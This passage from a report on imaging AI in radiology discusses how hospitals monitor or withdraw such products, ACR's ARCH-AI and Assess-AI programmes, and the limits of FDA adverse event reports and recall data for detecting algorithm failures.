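ACR advises practices to decide in advance who can take a product offline, and to consider specific stop rules. For most findings, nobody could tell when to apply a rule such as "withdraw if sensitivity falls below 85%". Better triggers are events that staff can observe, such as a day without outputs, a flag rate outside its limits for several weeks, or a set number of confirmed misses in the cases under review. Possible harm to a patient may also require a report to the maker or the FDA, which the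 next section covers.

Withdrawing a single-finding product removes one kind of alert. If one finding becomes unreliable in a shared model, the hospital may lose all eleven kinds unless its contract lets it switch findings off separately. Radiologists still read every scan after a triage product goes offline, but they need to know that urgent cases will no longer move up the queue. Withdrawal can be simple, as when Mayo retired its disconnected prostate algorithm because it already had a suitable alternative.

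### How many hospitals do this

Nobody seems to have counted how many hospitals test imaging AI before using it. For monitoring, the best figure is from a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the software's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) cites that survey and reports 2024 interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. Most of the projects the interviewees described had not reached full clinical use. Where monitoring took place, staff most often compared old reports with the software's outputs by hand. The interviewees had published on AI or taken an interest in it, so ordinary departments probably monitor less.

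The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a recognition programme, ARCH-AI, for sites that follow its recommended practices. ACR's *Site Attestation Information* requires each site to have a documented process for local experts to assess models on local data before long-term use. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) explains that sites attest to meeting the criteria, which are deliberately not prescriptive. Recognition therefore shows that a hospital says it has a process, but that process may test a model on 50 positive scans or on only five. ACR plans to use the practice parameter as the basis for a future accreditation programme like those it runs for scanners, which could be more demanding than ARCH-AI.

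The undated Radiology Business article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities were in ARCH-AI. Only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI, ACR's monitoring registry. Both programs have probably grown, but the gap suggests that setting up a process is much easier than supplying data.

### Small hospitals

One objection to local testing is that small hospitals cannot do it. A hospital with 2,000 eligible scans a year would need more than 12 years to collect 50 cases of a finding that appears in 0.2% of scans. It may also have no data scientist and no radiologist with time to label scans. No one pays the hospital for this testing either, as the College's members pointed out in the debate over the Harrison.ai petition. Medicare does pay extra for eligible inpatient use of Aidoc's foundation-model product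 for body CT, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

One response is for hospitals to pool data. Twenty-five hospitals that each take 10,000 scans a year would together collect 25,000 in about five weeks. Assess-AI takes a similar approach. Sites submit the software's outputs, scan details and reports without patients' names, and a language model extracts the findings from the reports. ACR accurately calls these findings "surrogate ground truth", since they have the weaknesses described above. Each site can then compare its agreement rate with national figures and with similar hospitals. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* list fees from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations.

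Pooling works well for detecting a fault at one site, such as a scanner upgrade that lowers agreement only there. It is less useful for detecting a fault in the model, because every hospital using that model would have the fault and each would look normal beside the others. The registry's coverage is also a problem for broad products. The 12 uses that ACR listed in 2026 include bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax, but none of the eleven findings in K252970. ACR also has a conflict of interest, because it charges for the registry it recommends.

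Outside laboratories could test products for many hospitals, and Chow and colleagues report that the Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of them. A laboratory could assemble hundreds of positive scans for each rare finding, which no small hospital can do, and could sign a confidentiality agreement to inspect the pretraining records. But it would not test the product on scans from each hospital's own machines and patients. If makers paid for the tests, the laboratory would also have a reason to please them, and the Coalition's members include companies as well as hospitals.

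The third option is for the maker to monitor the model. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns makers to track drift and system stability, and hospitals to check safety in everyday work. A maker can see the scores behind the alerts and compare many customers. Aidoc says the platform that delivers its body CT product monitors performance continuously and has analysed more than 100 million cases. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that 12 US health systems formed a consortium with the company in August 2026 to gather evidence and share lessons on governance.

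The conflict of interest is greatest when a hospital relies on the maker to monitor a model, because the maker would lose sales by reporting a decline in performance. Makers also need the hospital's reports to know whether an alert was right. Some of Chow and colleagues' interviewees said that approval to share data was slow and that vendors could not always monitor their products meaningfully. A hospital that relies on the maker should at least have a contractual right to export every output, so that a registry, a laboratory or a larger neighbouring hospital can repeat the analysis.

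## What recalls and adverse event reports show

When a hospital in the United States finds that a product misses disease, the main public channels for alerting other hospitals are adverse event reports and recalls. Both date from a time when medical devices were mostly hardware, and they suit a scanner with a broken part better than a neural network that overlooks a fracture.

### How a failure enters the record

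A device maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it recurred. Makers normally file within 30 days, or within five if they have to act quickly to protect the public (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual radiologists may report problems but don't have to. The FDA clearance letter for Aidoc's 2024 rib fracture program refers the company to these rules, which are the same for every kind of model.

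The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each one has a label (malfunction, injury or death) and a written account of what happened. A report does not establish the cause. In Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the owner of a surgical navigation system says the reports about it show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right that a single report can prove no more than that.

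A recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA sorts them into three classes: Class I covers products that could cause serious injury or death, Class II those that could cause temporary or reversible harm, and Class III those unlikely to cause harm. Hospitals can often keep a recalled device. For example, the FDA's *MRI System Correction* describes a Class I recall in which Siemens Healthineers corrects its MRI systems without removing them.

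A software patch can count as a recall. But if a company improves a weak network in a routine update and does not label it a recall, the update will not appear in the recall database.

### Why a missed finding rarely becomes a report

Suppose the rib fracture program raises no alert for a patient with four broken ribs. The radiologist reads the scan anyway, perhaps an hour later than with an alert, and finds the fractures. The patient gets the right treatment, and nobody has a reason to file an adverse event report. If the radiologist also misses the fractures, someone may discover the mistake weeks later. The software produced no error message and the radiologist signed the radiology report, so any investigation will start with the radiologist.

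A detector's misses may leave no trace in final reports if radiologists catch them. In Pedrini and colleagues' test in Geneva, Aidoc's detector missed 53 bleeds, but trainee radiologists found 47 of them and a senior radiologist found the other six. By the study's own reference standard, none of the 53 led to a wrong final report.

Even when someone notices a miss, it may not count as a malfunction. Aidoc's 2024 rib fracture version missed about one positive case in 20 in its test, so an occasional miss is expected. Babic and colleagues describe a similar problem with a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, that one case can't show whether the device failed. Poor calibration can be detected only across many patients, but MAUDE collects reports of single events. Physicians may also ignore a triage product they find useless, and they are unlikely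 to report it.

The FDA sometimes responds to a risk without a recall. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*, the agency warned that software for flagging a blocked large artery in the brain is meant only to prioritize scans. It was concerned that clinicians might not know this and might treat a scan without an alert as clear. Studies that count recalls or adverse event reports leave out such warnings.

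### Adverse event reports

Babic and colleagues linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products unrelated to imaging, a laboratory system that identifies bacteria (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275), accounted for 63% of the total. They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the four largest product codes account for 82%.

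Few of the reports concern software relevant to an imaging auditor. Two are under QAS, one of the two product codes that AuntMinnie lists for radiology triage software. None are under the other triage code or the two codes for software that both detects and diagnoses. CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound and nuclear medicine scanners account for 54. HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, accounts for another 101. The company may simply report more diligently, so the counts don't show that its product is 50 times as dangerous as triage software.

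Many reports are incomplete, and those on AI devices are worse than average.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The labels can mislead too. Two of the 943 reports carry the label "death", both for the glucose monitor. In one, the family made clear that the device was not involved, and in the other there was no sign that it was.

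The totals also depend on how researchers match reports to devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports for 691 devices, about half as many as Babic and colleagues found for 823 devices. Only 36 of the 691 devices had any reports.

More recent counts are larger but no easier to interpret. Ground News' summary of the Reuters investigation gives at least 1,401 reports involving AI devices, at least 115 of which mention a software or algorithm problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an earlier study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% of which described harm and 4% a near miss. They caution that such reports rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, the data transfer and the user.

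### Recalls

The most widely reported recall study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. It counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so one fault shared by several devices counts several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA "is not able to confirm" the figures.

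Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted this figure for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. The omission matters because, among the 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), companies had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

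In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, the recall rate was also higher for devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than for devices with one (2.6%). Most of this gap disappeared in a statistical model that included hardware, reported problems and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware, the model's estimate of first-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped widely. The model is designed to shrink weak effects, so it may understate the benefit of a study. Still, the recall data are not strong evidence that a clinical study would have prevented recalls of imaging software.

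Radiology devices had a recall rate of 4.3%, close to the 4.8% for all devices. The radiology figure includes scanners, and Ren and colleagues do not give a separate rate for radiology software sold on its own.

Adverse event reports gave little warning of many recalls. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE, and they searched regulators' websites in 18 countries for the safety notices that manufacturers must issue in Europe. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

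### Faults in the algorithm and faults around it

The recall studies mostly describe ordinary software and hardware faults. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 85 of them to software. Their examples include flipped images, lost data and a program that could bring up another patient's scan during a comparison. Low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment, is the stated reason for only one of the 40 devices. Two other devices gave false results because of faulty laboratory chemicals. Lin and colleagues identify devices only by letter, so the one with low sensitivity may not be an imaging product.

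Lee and colleagues put 109 of their 182 recalls under "diagnostic or measurement errors". This category describes what went wrong for the user rather than which part of the product failed, so it may include errors that the algorithm didn't cause, such as those from a flipped image or a bad batch of chemicals.

The official causes of recalls are also imprecise. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng et al., 2025) sorts 162 recalls by the root cause in the FDA's data. "Software design" accounted for 68 (42%), and companies were still investigating another 37. A network that misses small fractures and a viewer that cuts off the end of a report could both fall under software design. None of the 42 root causes it lists concerns training data, although a biased training set is one of the most likely reasons for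 a network to fail.

### Three imaging cases

The clearest example of a missed diagnosis involves a hospital patient whose HeartFlow analysis in January 2019 was negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan led doctors to recognise the earlier result as a false negative. They urgently sent the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and the software had worked properly. Babic and colleagues, who retell the case from MAUDE, do not describe any correction to the product. The report counts as an injury involving an AI device, but it provides no basis for estimating how often the algorithm fails.

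In a second case, the maker of InteleShare, a program for viewing scans, recalled it in November 2025 because its ruler could give the wrong length. According to RecallCheck's *Intelerad InteleShare software, with ProViewer component* (2025), a copy of the FDA's record, the fault appeared only when the user reconstructed a scan in several planes in the InteleShare viewer and then rotated it by hand. The recall was Class II because a wrong measurement could lead to a misdiagnosis. The record does not describe the ruler as AI. Anyone who repeats the steps can reproduce the error and check whether a patch removes it, which is rarely possible when a neural network misses an unusual fracture.

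The third case, also a Class II recall, involved no wrong output. In December 2025 Siemens recalled three brain CT analysis applications from 88 units because the applications had no 510(k) clearance on those CT systems, according to RecallCheck's *NAEOTOM Alpha Software applications* (2025). The correction was to remove them. Counting recalls alone would give the missing clearance the same weight as a detector that missed strokes.

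The best candidate for a pure algorithm fault in imaging is a report about Sonio Detect, Samsung's AI software for ultrasound. Gadget Review's *AI Enters the Operating Room* says the software reportedly misidentified parts of a fetus's body in June 2025. Samsung maintains there is no safety issue, and the public account has too little detail to tell who is right.

### Products built on a foundation model

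The data in these studies end too early to compare task-specific models with adapted foundation models. The FDA did not clear K243548, the rib fracture version that Aidoc says it built on a foundation model, until December 2024.

| Study | AI devices covered | Latest clearances covered | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | End of 2023 | 943 adverse event reports |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | 489 reports, 113 recalls |
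| Chen and colleagues | 878 | March 2024 | 162 recalls |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | November 2024 at the latest | 182 recalls |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 recalled devices |

Reuters' count is more recent and could include reports about foundation-model products, but it does not separate them from other reports. General web searches for recalls or adverse event reports on Aidoc's products return only clearance documents. This is weak evidence that no such recalls or reports exist, because a web search does not query the FDA's databases. To settle the question, someone would have to search MAUDE and the recall database for each product, including DeepHealth's Chest XRay, by name and by 510(k) number.

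Finding no recalls would still be only weak evidence of a low recall risk. Aidoc has four cleared products that it describes as built on a foundation model, and DeepHealth has one. If each had the 2.1% chance of recall that Ren and colleagues found for standalone software, the chance of no recalls among the five would be 0.979⁵, or 90%. If foundation models tripled the risk, the chance of no recalls would still be 72%. These products are also new. Among recalled devices, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and K252970, the program for eleven findings, will not be that old until spring 2027.

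Researchers who repeat the analysis in a few years will have to work out which products belong in which group, because the MAUDE form has no field for model type. They could look up the 510(k) number and read the public summary, but Aidoc's 2024 rib fracture summary does not mention a foundation model, so they would probably misclassify that product. A product's type can also change between versions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had gone through software version updates. Unless a report identifies the version, researchers could attribute a failure of an old small network to the foundation model that replaced it.

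Recall records are somewhat better at identifying the software involved. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ARTIS Pheno* (2026), on an X-ray system, lists the software versions and two 510(k) numbers. Such records could help researchers trace a fault to a release, but they would still need the maker to tell them which backbone that release contained.

### Equal counts and different failure rates

Even if every product were in the right group, comparing report counts would be misleading without the number of scans each product had processed. In the invented example below, a small network and an adapted foundation model each have ten reports of missed fractures in a year.

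| | Small network | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of missed fractures | 10 | 10 |
| Scans processed | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 scans | 5 | 0.25 |
| Share of misses that someone reports | 2% | 0.1% |
| Actual misses | 500 | 10,000 |
| Actual misses per 100,000 scans | 250 | 250 |

By report count the two products look equal. Dividing by the number of scans makes the small network look 20 times worse. But the small network's users report a far larger share of its misses, perhaps because its maker asks them to, and both products actually miss fractures at the same rate. The calculation is

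misses per scan = reports / (share of misses reported × scans processed).

A maker usually knows how many scans its software has processed, but nobody knows what share of misses users report. Estimating that share would require experts to reread a sample of scans. Comparing two products by reported misses per scan also assumes that fractures are equally common among their patients. If fractures were twice as common in one group, the same sensitivity would produce twice as many misses per scan.

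Products that cover many findings complicate this further. K252970 checks each scan for eleven findings, so it has eleven chances to be wrong. Even if it received three times as many reports per scan as a rib fracture program, it could still be more accurate per finding. Readers could only tell if each report specified the finding involved.

### Proposals for better reporting

Babic and colleagues want makers to update the FDA every quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions in which hospitals use the device have changed substantially. Makers would also check for differences between patient groups and for similar patients getting very different results. These updates could reveal gradual declines that single reports miss. Babic and colleagues concede that "substantially" is vague and that a maker may not know its users' patients have changed.

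Another proposal is to have serious injuries and deaths independently investigated before anyone files a report. This would have kept the two unrelated deaths out of the "death" category, but it would delay reports that the FDA may need within days. It would be safer to file quickly, mark the cause as unknown and correct the entry after an investigation.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective testing, or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Either could expose a detector with poor sensitivity in ordinary practice, but would do little about missing paperwork or a faulty measurement tool. An expiry date could also take a useful product away from hospitals because a small company was slow to finish its study. The local accuracy studies support prospective testing better than the recall figures do.

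British guidance defines reportable incidents more broadly. A draft of *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, from the Royal College of Radiologists, tells departments to report incidents to the national regulator independently of the vendor, including any event that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment or nearly caused an injury. A delayed diagnosis could therefore qualify even if the patient recovered fully. The guidance itself also encourages departments to tell the College when they start using a new AI device. That would give researchers a rough count of the sites using each product, but not of the scans.

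Wider duties help only if people know about them. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Radiology, cites a survey in which only 29% of respondents who used AI devices said they were familiar with the rules on devices and on monitoring them after sale. Radiologists who don't know what to report will not fill in a longer form. Even on the existing form, the field for the event's location was empty or uninformative in all 943 reports.

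The software could fill in much of the missing information. When a radiologist marks an output as wrong, the program could add its version, the name of its backbone, the finding and the threshold to a draft report. The maker could tell the FDA how many scans each version had processed. Makers may object that these volumes and their choice of backbone are trade secrets. The FDA could keep the exact figures confidential and publish failure rates in broad ranges, with a warning that a higher rate may only mean that a maker's customers report more often.
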